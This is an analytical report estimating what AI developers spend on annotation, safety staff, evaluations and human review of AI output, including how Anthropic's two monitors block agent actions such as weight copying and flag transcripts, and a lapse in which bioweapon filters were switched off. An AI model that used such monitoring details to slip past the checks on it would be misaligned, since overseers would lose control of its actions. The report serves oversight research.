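Scale's $2 billion is a forecast and may be out of date. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale, and OpenAI then stopped using it for annotation, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025). Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost Meta's business after a security breach. When customers switch vendors, one company may grow by taking business from another, so a single company's revenue is a poor guide to how fast the market is growing.

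Mercor's 2026 revenue will probably be well below its latest run rate. If the run rate rose steadily from $2 billion at the end of June to $3 billion at the end of October and then stayed level, revenue would be about $1.33 billion in the second half and $1.95 billion for the year.

Payments to workers are lower still. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, says that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Of the $614 million that customers spent in the first half of 2026, contractors would have earned $409 million, or $2.3 million a day. This fits Sacra's statement that daily payments have exceeded $2 million.

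### From revenue to developers' spending

Adding up vendors' revenues doesn't directly give what AI developers spend. The estimate needs three corrections:

developers' spending = vendors' revenue − sales to other customers − work counted twice + in-house annotation

Mercor got 91 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. The remaining 9 percent, about $55 million, came from other customers, such as businesses that want to test their own AI agents. Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, so the correction for other customers could become much larger.

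Adding up vendors' revenues counts some spending twice when vendors hire each other. If a developer pays one vendor $10 million, and that vendor pays another $6 million to do part of the job, their revenues add up to $16 million, although the developer spent only $10 million. But the total omits what developers spend on in-house annotation, because their own staff's salaries aren't vendor revenue.

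The next table applies the corrections to the 2025 revenues of Mercor, Surge and Scale. The low estimate assumes that Scale's revenue stayed at its 2024 level, and the high estimate assumes that Scale met its forecast. Apart from Mercor's 9 percent, the correction percentages are guesses.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the three vendors | $2.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
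| After removing other customers (20% or 9%) | $2.1 billion | $3.4 billion |
| After removing work counted twice (10% or 0%) | $1.9 billion | $3.4 billion |
| After adding in-house work (10% or 50%) | $2.1 billion | $5.1 billion |

Estimates for the whole market are higher. The Substack writer willdepue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that spending across all vendors is roughly $7 billion a year, excluding developers' in-house work. *Feeding the machine*, a feature article on the industry, says there are no good statistics but reports rough estimates from investors and insiders of over $10 billion a year, most of it from about five companies.

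Smaller vendors explain some of the gap, and growth since 2025 may explain more. The $7 billion may also include run rates, since willdepue puts Mercor's revenue at $2 billion, which matches its June 2026 run rate but not its revenue for any full year completed by then. He also counts data collection costs, which can include much besides annotation. For 2026, $7 billion to $10 billion is a reasonable estimate, but it could easily be off by a few billion dollars.

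### Prices and the move toward experts

Mercor's experts earn more than $85 an hour on average, according to Sacra. If they receive two thirds of what the customer pays, the customer pays about $127 an hour.

Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI* reports that in October 2025 Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors and was paying them over $1.5 million a day. At the same $85 an hour, that buys about 124,000 hours of work a week, or about 3,100 people working full time. Foody now counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but most of them can't be doing much annotation in any given week.

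Reliable averages for general annotation are harder to find, and prices differ between vendors even for similar work. TBPN Digest reports that Surge charged two to five times as much as Scale. The table below assumes that a general annotator earns $12 an hour and that the vendor keeps a third of the price in every row. The times are also assumptions.

| Item | Worker's pay per hour | Time needed | Price to the developer |
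|---|---|---|---|
| General comparison of two answers | $12 | 5 minutes | $1.50 |
| Expert comparison of two answers | $85 | 15 minutes | $32 |
| Expert rubric for one task | $85 | 1 hour | $128 |
| Expert task with files and a solution | $85 | 8 hours | $1,020 |

On these assumptions, a million dollars buys about 667,000 general comparisons or 980 expert tasks. A developer that moves its budget from general to expert work can therefore spend more and get far fewer human judgments.

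Developers seem to be making that move. According to willdepue, the market is shifting from unskilled labeling to specialist workflows, live environments and evaluations, and revenues are still rising. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the example of GDPval, an OpenAI test of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. The experts who helped create it averaged 14 years of experience, and many of the tasks take a person several hours.

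Vendors now have large computing bills too. Foody says that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on employees' salaries, which don't include payments to contractors. So some of the money developers spend on annotation pays for computing.

### Data budgets and compute budgets

OpenAI is the only leading developer with a leaked data budget. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on training data "this year" and expected that spending to fall to $200 million a year by the end of the decade. The article appears to date from 2026, but the forecast may be considerably older, so it isn't clear which year the $500 million is for.

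The year matters because OpenAI's compute spending has grown quickly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026.

| Year of the $500 million budget | Compute spending it is compared with | Data relative to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5 billion for research compute | 10% |
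| 2025 | $9 billion for training | 5.6% |
| 2026 | $19 billion for training | 2.6% |

OpenAI's $500 million budget also looks low beside the estimates for the whole market. If five companies pay 80 percent of $10 billion, they spend an average of $1.6 billion each, more than three times that much. OpenAI may have raised its budget since the forecast, or the budget may cover only some kinds of data. The market estimate could also be too high.

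Anthropic's data budget is unknown, but estimates of its total spending give a rough upper limit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on inference. The remaining $2.9 billion covered data, salaries and everything else. Even if half of that went to data, which seems unlikely, Anthropic would have spent about a third as much on data as on training compute. The limit could be too low if the $4.1 billion for training includes some data as well as compute.

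Forecasts of spending on data in 2030 differ widely. The essay by willdepue predicts that developers will start to invest in data on a similar scale to compute, and that the industry will spend over $100 billion a year on data. OpenAI's leaked budget suggests a much smaller share for data. The company expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Even if it spent $500 million a year on data for five years, the total would equal only 0.4 percent of that amount.

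Recent growth rates don't settle the disagreement. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 3.4 times its average for a half-year in 2025, so it roughly kept up with compute spending. Surge's revenue seems to have grown by less than 50% between 2024 and 2025. If most vendors grew like Surge, data is becoming a smaller part of developers' budgets.

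### Does human data cost more than compute?

In 2025, Zhu and Kang argued in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that high-quality human data had become the main marginal cost of training a leading model. They compared the combined 2024 revenues of major annotation firms, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the combined compute costs of the final training runs for leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The revenues were about 3.1 times the compute costs.

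The comparison is between a whole market's revenue and the compute spending on a handful of training runs. Developers also buy data for experiments, unreleased models and smaller products, so the compute total should include those too. Zhu and Kang acknowledge in a footnote that they leave out the research before a final run, but that research uses most of the compute.

According to Epoch AI, final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. If data cost 3.1 times as much as final runs, it would cost about 30 percent as much as all research compute. The figure would be 38 percent using Z.ai's share for final runs and 70 percent using MiniMax's. At a ratio of 3.1, data would cost more than research compute only if final runs took more than 32 percent of research compute spending, and they took less than that at all three companies.

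The totals for 2024 support the same conclusion. Scale and Surge together earned about $2 billion, and Mercor was still small. OpenAI alone spent $3 billion on training compute that year, according to reports collected by Epoch AI, and an additional amount on other research compute.

Zhu and Kang also report that annotation costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They say that Mercor largely drove the increase in annotation costs and that they don't expect such growth to continue. The 88-fold figure can hardly describe the whole market. If vendors earned about $2 billion in 2024, their combined 2023 revenue would have been only $23 million, which is not believable for a group that includes Scale. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

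Their two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per label. Reinforcement learning for the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 took about $500,000 of compute and about 140,000 training examples. At $100 each, the examples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, took $360 of compute and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000.

Human data would still cost more than compute if the price per example were much lower. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. But the estimates of data costs assume that people labeled every example, and Zhu and Kang note that a developer can instead take answers from another model. MiniMax also spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, so even $14 million spent on data would have been about a tenth of that.

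The argument is strongest for a small team that adapts an existing model. Such a team does little pretraining and runs few large experiments, so expert annotation could easily be its largest expense. For a leading developer, the available figures suggest that data costs substantially less than research compute.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training datasets of 64 models from scratch. Developers seldom pay for most of that text, so the estimate supports an argument about what they should pay and can't be used to estimate their current spending.

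### How much of the bill is oversight

No vendor or developer has published a breakdown of annotation spending by product, so any estimate has to assume one. The breakdown below gives the most weight to expert tasks and environments because recent accounts of the market emphasize them.

The low estimate uses the middle definition of oversight, which includes only checks whose main purpose is safety. It counts 8 percent of ratings and rubrics, because about 8 percent of the prompts used to train DeepSeek-R1 concerned harmlessness. It also counts all adversarial tests and a tenth of evaluations, on the assumption that most evaluations measure how useful a model is.

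The high estimate uses the broad definition, which includes any judging of a model's output, so it counts all spending on ratings, rubrics and evaluations. It also counts a quarter of spending on environments, as an allowance for building the tests that score an agent's work. Both estimates leave out demonstrations, which show a model what to do but don't check its work.

| Purchase | Assumed share of spending | Counted as oversight, low | Counted as oversight, high |
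|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and expert tasks | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Training environments | 30% | 0% | 25% |
| Preference ratings | 15% | 8% | 100% |
| Rubrics | 15% | 8% | 100% |
| Evaluations | 8% | 10% | 100% |
| Adversarial tests | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| *Oversight share of all spending* | | *5.2%* | *47.5%* |

On the narrow definition, the share would be close to zero. Only annotation bought for safety research would count, such as expert ratings that test whether a new critic works, and that is probably a tiny part of the market.

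Applying these shares to a market of $7 billion to $10 billion gives an estimate of about $360 million to $4.8 billion a year for oversight. Most of this range comes from how oversight is defined, since the high share is about 9 times the low share, while the high market total is only 1.4 times the low total. Better revenue figures would therefore narrow the estimate much less than a breakdown of what developers buy and why.

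The low estimate is closer to what most people would mean by spending on safety. Foody says that AI developers want models that do "economically valuable work", and willdepue describes the purchases almost entirely as a way to make models more capable. A tax expert who writes a rubric for an accounting task is checking the model's work, but the developer is paying to make the model better at accounting.

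A shift in the product mix can also change the share, even if developers check their models as carefully as before. Suppose environments grow from 30 to 50 percent of spending, while ratings and rubrics shrink from 15 to 5 percent each. The low estimate would fall from 5.2 to 3.6 percent and the high one from 47.5 to 32.5 percent. Some of the checking would have moved from paid raters to automatic tests, which people write once and chips run many times. AI labels can lower the share in the same way.

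Even full access to the invoices would leave some spending hard to classify. A doctor might write a rubric with 20 criteria and spend half the time on the two that penalize dangerous advice. Safety would then account for 10 percent of the cost if it is divided by number of criteria, but 50 percent if it is divided by time.

Under almost any of these assumptions, annotation-based oversight is a small part of a large developer's total spending. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025. If $500 million of that went to data, all of it annotation, oversight cost between $26 million and $238 million, or 0.08 to 0.7 percent of the total. If OpenAI instead paid the $1.6 billion implied by the larger market estimate, the range would be 0.2 to 2.2 percent.

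## Estimating the human labor in safety research, evaluation and review

Developers buy annotation from outside firms, so there are invoices for it. Most of the other people who oversee AI systems are salaried, and outsiders have to estimate how many there are. Safety researchers look for better ways to check and correct models, evaluators test models before release, and reviewers read the conversations and agent actions that monitors flag. A single headcount for all this labor is hard to interpret because evaluation is needed for each new model, while review is needed for each day's traffic.

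### Safety researchers

The best-known recent count comes from Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, which describes its estimate as rough. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

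*Safety's rounding error* objects that Olson doesn't define a safety role. Alignment research, red teaming, policy, and trust and safety (the work of enforcing a company's rules for users) are different jobs, and only some of them are research.

Counting only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability gives far smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, uses this rule and estimates 15 full-time equivalents at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Its author estimated the size of some teams from their research agendas and publications, and has conceded that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic could be too low because both companies have grown quickly.

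The two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions, because hiring can hardly explain so large a difference over six months. OpenAI's Superalignment team had roughly 25 members when the company disbanded it in 2024, which suggests that 15 is a plausible size for a dedicated research team but a poor estimate of how many people work on safety overall.

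The number of safety staff at Google DeepMind depends heavily on the counting rule. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists groups for interpretability and "amplified oversight", which are clearly research. It also lists a group that runs evaluations and maintains the company's safety framework, and another whose work includes banning accounts and training models to refuse requests. A count of safety roles would include all four groups, but a narrow count would leave out most of the last two.

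The estimated share of labor also depends on whether the total includes all staff or only research staff. At a hypothetical developer with 4,000 employees, 1,000 of them in research, 60 safety researchers make up 1.5 percent of all staff but 6 percent of research staff. Adding 120 evaluators, reviewers and policy staff raises the share of all staff to 4.5 percent. Those 120 people count toward the share of research staff only if they work in research.

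If each person costs $1 million per year, OpenAI's 200 safety staff would cost $200 million, or about 0.6 percent of the $34 billion the company reportedly spent in 2025. Fifteen researchers would cost $15 million, or 0.04 percent.

For the whole field, including nonprofits and universities, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. Its author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Some of the growth may reflect generous counting. In a comment on the analysis, an employee of CFI, a research center listed at 25 full-time equivalents, says that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of transformative AI, which would reduce its entry to about six. Another commenter points to a very large social science literature on AI governance and a list of safety organizations would miss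 much of that work.

### Publications as a measure of effort

Publications are easier to count than people. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

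The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. But the method covered only Anthropic's main research page, and many of the company's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, including work on inoculation prompting and detecting lies. If 30 of the 86 posts were about safety and the method missed another 20 safety posts, the share would be 47 percent instead of 35 percent. If most of the missing posts were recent, they would also account for some of the decline.

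Another fault biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Leading companies seldom publish research that would help competitors build better models, so safety takes up a larger share of what they publish than of what they do. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its general-purpose models, which lowers its safety share compared with the other two. The method also gives a short blog post the same weight as a paper that took ten people a year. The author considers this equal weighting the biggest fault and suggests that a better version use preprints.

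Conference papers give a longer and more uniform record. A language model classified the papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, using their titles and abstracts. The table shows how many it classified as AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
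| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

*The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML.*

The missing conference probably makes little difference, because the safety share has been similar at all three conferences. The definition of a safety paper matters more. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 457 are about alignment training, much of which is mixed-purpose work. Excluding them lowers safety's share of all papers over the period from 4.2 to 3.4 percent.

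Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew more than 15-fold, while the estimated number of technical safety staff only doubled. Those staff can't have become eight times as productive, so most of the new papers seem to come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers with available full text in 2026.

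The conference share is therefore a reasonable sign of academic interest in safety, but weak evidence of how the leading developers divide their staff. Over eight years, researchers from Google DeepMind appeared on 107 of the safety papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51.

### Evaluators

A system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, describes the tests and their results in much more detail than the labor behind them. When the hours are not stated, a reader can start a rough estimate from the names and dates on a published evaluation.

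METR's assessment of research at Anthropic ran from August to October 2026 and drew on internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Globaia, a site that charts data on AI, lists four authors for the assessment. If all four worked on nothing else for three months, it took 12 person-months of labor, which would cost $300,000 at an assumed $25,000 per person per month. The real figure could be lower if the four had other projects, or higher if it included uncredited colleagues and the Anthropic employees who answered questions and reviewed the report for redactions.

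Access also limits what evaluators can learn in the time they spend. According to Globaia, the assessment was meant to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached any conclusions on it.

Two weeks after the assessment, METR published a broader update on the abilities of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which lists eleven contributors. Part of the work is baselining, in which skilled people attempt the same tasks as the models so that evaluators know how long each task takes a person. Baselining takes more labor as models improve and evaluators need longer tasks. Three people each attempting 50 tasks of 16 hours would need 2,400 hours in total, which is more than a year of one person's work. The same number of 32-hour tasks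 would take twice as long. By April 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about 17 hours half the time, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Evaluators' cash budgets can understate the resources they use. METR says AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. Those tokens may be worth a lot, since METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of AI models at list prices, more than the assumed labor cost of the whole Anthropic assessment.

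The cost of government testing is also hard to estimate. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million of public money. That money had to cover research as well as tests, so dividing it by the number of models tested would overstate the cost of an evaluation.

### Reviewing the work of Anthropic's agents

Anthropic's September 2026 measurements make it possible to estimate reviewers' work. In August, about 30,000 AI agents worked simultaneously on the company's most-used internal platform, and over the month they made more than a billion decisions. According to Globaia, two monitors check them.

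The first monitor reads every action before it runs, to stop fast, irreversible harm such as an agent copying a model's weights. It blocks about one action in 47,000, and people review each blocked action within a week.

The second monitor reads everything afterwards, looking for signs of slower harms such as misalignment. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Classifiers then sort the flagged transcripts, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person.

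If each decision counts as one action, the first monitor blocked about 21,000 actions in August:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 47,000 ≈ 21,300

If a person needs five minutes to review each case, the work takes about 1,770 hours a month. A full-time employee works about 173 hours a month, so Anthropic would need about ten reviewers. The five minutes is an assumption, and the real time could be much shorter for an obvious false alarm and much longer for a suspicious case. At one minute per case, Anthropic would need two reviewers, and at 15 minutes it would need 31.

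The next table applies the same five minutes to each stage of checking.

| Cases | Number per week | Hours of review per week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 50–100 million | 4.2–8.3 million | 104,000–208,000 |
| Transcripts the second monitor flags | 100,000 | 8,300 | 208 |
| Actions the first monitor blocks | 4,900 | 410 | 10 |
| Most serious flagged transcripts | 50 | 4 | 0.1 |

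Five minutes is probably too short for the last row. A serious case might take a full day to investigate, and 50 of those a week would occupy another ten people. Even so, no company could hire enough people to do the reading that the monitors and classifiers replace.

It is less certain that people read all the blocked actions. The Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* puts human review at about 50 cases a week and lists no separate review of blocked actions. If people saw only those 50 cases, the job could take a few hours a week. Globaia's more detailed description makes the larger estimate more likely. The reviewers might also be the employees who started the agents, in which case the cost would fall on research teams and the accounts would show no review department.

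A small number of cases can mean that the agents behave well, that the classifiers escalate only the most suspicious behavior, or that the monitors miss problems. Without a detection rate, it is impossible to tell whether ten reviewers are enough. The Korean summary suggests that Anthropic publish how often its monitors detect known failures, and that independent testers try to get past them.

Reviewers of customers' conversations rely on a similar filter. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds and scores its priority for human review. On one model, this method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

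That is a low rate, but harmless conversations are so common that false alarms can still outnumber real cases. Out of a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, the method would flag 780 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 900 hours. The priority score lets a smaller team start with the worst cases, but the team may never read a harmful conversation with a low score.

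Reviewers may also see nothing because a monitor is switched off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month lapse in the classifiers for conversations with paid contractors. A configuration setting had turned off both the blocking and the logs that would have alerted staff. Anthropic later had a model scan the conversations it had kept, and people checked 62 that the model had tagged as high-risk and were not from red teaming. They found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. Reading all 133 million conversations at one minute each would have taken about 1,100 person-years.

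### Checking agents as part of another job

Dedicated reviewers do only part of the human review of AI output. Any employee who uses an agent also has to decide how much of its work to check, and no safety headcount includes the time spent on those checks.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck and describe employees building tools to see what their agents are doing.

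If employees read only a tenth of that output, they would spend 5 percent of their week on it. For every 1,000 employees, that equals 50 full-time workers, five times the estimate for reviewing blocked actions. Some of this reading is oversight only in a broad sense, because an employee who reads an agent's sales report mostly wants to know what is in it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If people still checked every line at the old speed, reviewing a quarter's code would take eight times as many hours.

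Checking also causes delays that payroll figures don't include. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person. Some of these agents are waiting for approval, which is oversight, but others may only need a missing fact or a decision about what to do next.

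### When agents do the safety research

As agents take over safety research, its cost moves from salaries to compute. An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 allows a rough comparison of human and agent labor. The research problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on it for about a week and closed 23 percent of the gap between the baseline and the best possible performance. Claude agents then worked for a total of 800 hours and closed 97 percent, according to a summary by Gaugr.

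| | Human researchers | Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Two people for about a week | 800 agent-hours |
| Share of the gap closed | 23% | 97% |
| Cost | About $20,000 in salaries (assumed) | About $18,000 in compute |

The salary figure is based on five working days at $2,000 per person per day. On that basis the two efforts cost nearly the same, but one would be counted as staff spending and the other as compute. The agents made much more progress for a similar amount of money, but the problem suited them because people had chosen it and written a scoring rubric that let the agents measure their own progress. Much safety research has no such score, so someone has to judge whether the results mean anything.

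A shift like this can make safety effort look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on safety researchers and another $20 million on their compute, out of a total compute bill of $1 billion. It then replaces half the researchers with $10 million worth of agents. Safety's share of compute rises from 2 to about 3 percent and the number of safety researchers falls by half, while total spending on safety research stays at $40 million. A compute share such as Anthropic's 6 percent therefore has to be read alongside a matching figure for staff.

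OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for researchers in general. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. At the same assumed $2,000 a day for a person, $600 of inference is 23 percent of the combined cost of a researcher and their agents, and $7,000 is 78 percent. OpenAI valued the inference at the prices customers pay, so its own costs are probably lower.

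People still have to supervise the agents. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A safety researcher who hands experiments to agents may spend most of the day checking their work, and this change would not show up in a headcount.

Agent-hours are a poor measure of human labor. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Counting both as labor would make its research staff look about four times as large as it is, although an agent-hour can cost far less than an hour of a person's time and produce quite different work. It is better to record people's work in hours and agents' work in dollars or GPU-hours, and to compare the two in money.

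Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of spending on AI research, the part spent on things like compute rather than on people. Their proposal covers AI research as a whole, but a company could calculate the same share for safety research. A second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI, published in November 2026, already compares the company's use of agents with its labor costs and tracks how researchers spend their time. If it reported safety researchers separately, outsiders could see whether agents were adding to the human effort on safety or replacing it.

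## Replacing human judgments with AI critics

An AI critic can save human labor in three ways. It can label answers in place of a person, point out possible faults to help a person judge faster or more accurately, or send people only the doubtful answers. Each use still needs some human data, and the savings depend on how often the critic is wrong.

### Cost per correct judgment

The price of a judgment is a poor guide to its real cost, because errors cost money too. A wrong label can teach a model a bad habit, and someone may have to find and repair the damage. If a judgment costs p, a fraction e of judgments are wrong, and each error does L worth of damage, then

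cost per correct judgment = (p + e × L) ÷ (1 − e)

Suppose an expert charges $10 per judgment and is wrong 5 percent of the time, while an AI critic costs 10 cents and is wrong 15 percent of the time.

| Damage per error | Expert's cost per correct judgment | Critic's cost per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10.53 | $0.12 |
| $20 | $11.58 | $3.65 |
| $84 | $14.95 | $14.94 |
| $200 | $21.05 | $35.41 |

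If each error costs $20, the critic costs less than a third as much as the expert. If each error costs $200, the critic costs two thirds more than the expert. The critic would suit a job like ranking chatbot answers by tone, where one bad label among thousands does little harm, while the expert would be cheaper for approving code that could expose customers' data.

Reducing the critic's error rate would help much more than reducing its price. Making the critic free would raise the break-even point only from $84 to $85 of damage per error, while cutting its error rate to 10 percent would raise it to $178.

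### Critics that give the label

AI labels became prominent with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to be harmless without human labels for harmlessness. They wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. In the first stage, a model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful output, criticized each answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and another model picked the better one according to a principle. Those choices helped train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

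The AI made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons to train the reward model, but people still made 135,296 helpfulness comparisons and wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. That test somewhat favored the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that weren't evasive, while the older human labels had tended to reward evasion. The AI's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. With the largest models, rewriting answers without a critique first made little difference.

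In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained some models at Google on labels from people and others on labels from the language model PaLM 2. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the two kinds of model equally often. In conversations designed to test harmlessness, the evaluators rated 88 percent of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76 percent after training on human feedback, and 64 percent before either.

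Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. The AI figure covers reading an 830-token prompt twice and writing a short rationale each time. The answers swap order between readings to offset any preference for the first one. The figure uses GPT-4's price, although PaLM 2 did the labeling. The human figure applies Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words to a 304-word comparison and leaves out the cost of training annotators. At these prices, Constitutional AI's harmlessness labels would have cost about $11,000 with AI labelers and $122,000 with human ones.

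PaLM 2 agreed with the human label on 78 percent of summary comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 73 to 77 percent. If we treat agreement as accuracy and ignore the damage from errors, a correct label costs about 8 cents from the AI and 89 cents from a person. The AI's agreement rate is probably inflated, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on comparisons where the human annotator had been confident. The smallest version of PaLM 2 agreed with people only 63 percent of the time, and in 56 percent of comparisons it picked the answer in the same position after the two answers were swapped.

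The price gap has since widened. Lambert puts a human preference label at $1 or more in 2026 and an AI label at less than 1 cent. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that having three people check an AI's explanation of an image costs 60 cents, while having GPT-6 Astra do it costs 1.7 cents. The AI judge was stricter than the people, rejecting 33 of the 271 explanations that most of them accepted, so a developer using it as a filter would discard about 12 percent of the good ones.

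AI critics that grade against rubrics can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests AI agents on software design, two people graded 852 rubric items and agreed on 89.6 percent. A single AI judgment agreed with a person 89.9 percent of the time. This doesn't prove the critic is as good as a person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that when human raters disagree, combining their labels into one often makes AI judges look as good as people or better.

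Performance also depends on what the critic reads. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges that didn't see the source document reached a balanced accuracy of at most 59 percent, where guessing gives 50. Judges that did see it reached at least 78 percent. Leaving out the document saves tokens but loses most of the judges' advantage over guessing.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested an even cheaper kind of critic, which returns only a probability for each permitted answer. One such model, Jev, made about 5,000 judgments for 6 cents. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 325 times as much, or about $20. The three language models in the main test were significantly more accurate than Jev in only 4 of 27 comparisons. But the price difference matters little if errors are expensive. Gemini's judgments cost about 0.4 cents each, so if an error does $1 of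 damage, Gemini is worth the price if it is half a percentage point more accurate than Jev.

None of these critics was reliable on every task. When people had rated an assistant's replies on a scale, always giving the same grade for each criterion would have matched their ratings 60 percent of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models did.

### Critics that help a person judge

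An AI critic may not reduce the total time people spend evaluating a model's work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labelers who saw a model's critiques found more flaws but took about as long as they did without them, or slightly longer because they had more to write down. They therefore spent less time per flaw found.

OpenAI applied this idea to computer code with CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code. OpenAI used those rankings to train a reward model, which it then used to train CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew which bug to look for, they agreed more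 often about which critique was better. McAleese and colleagues estimate that without this training, a critic would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs.

| Comparison | Type of bug | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person | Inserted | More than 80% |
| CriticGPT over a person | Naturally occurring | 63% |
| A person with CriticGPT over a person alone | Naturally occurring | 60% |

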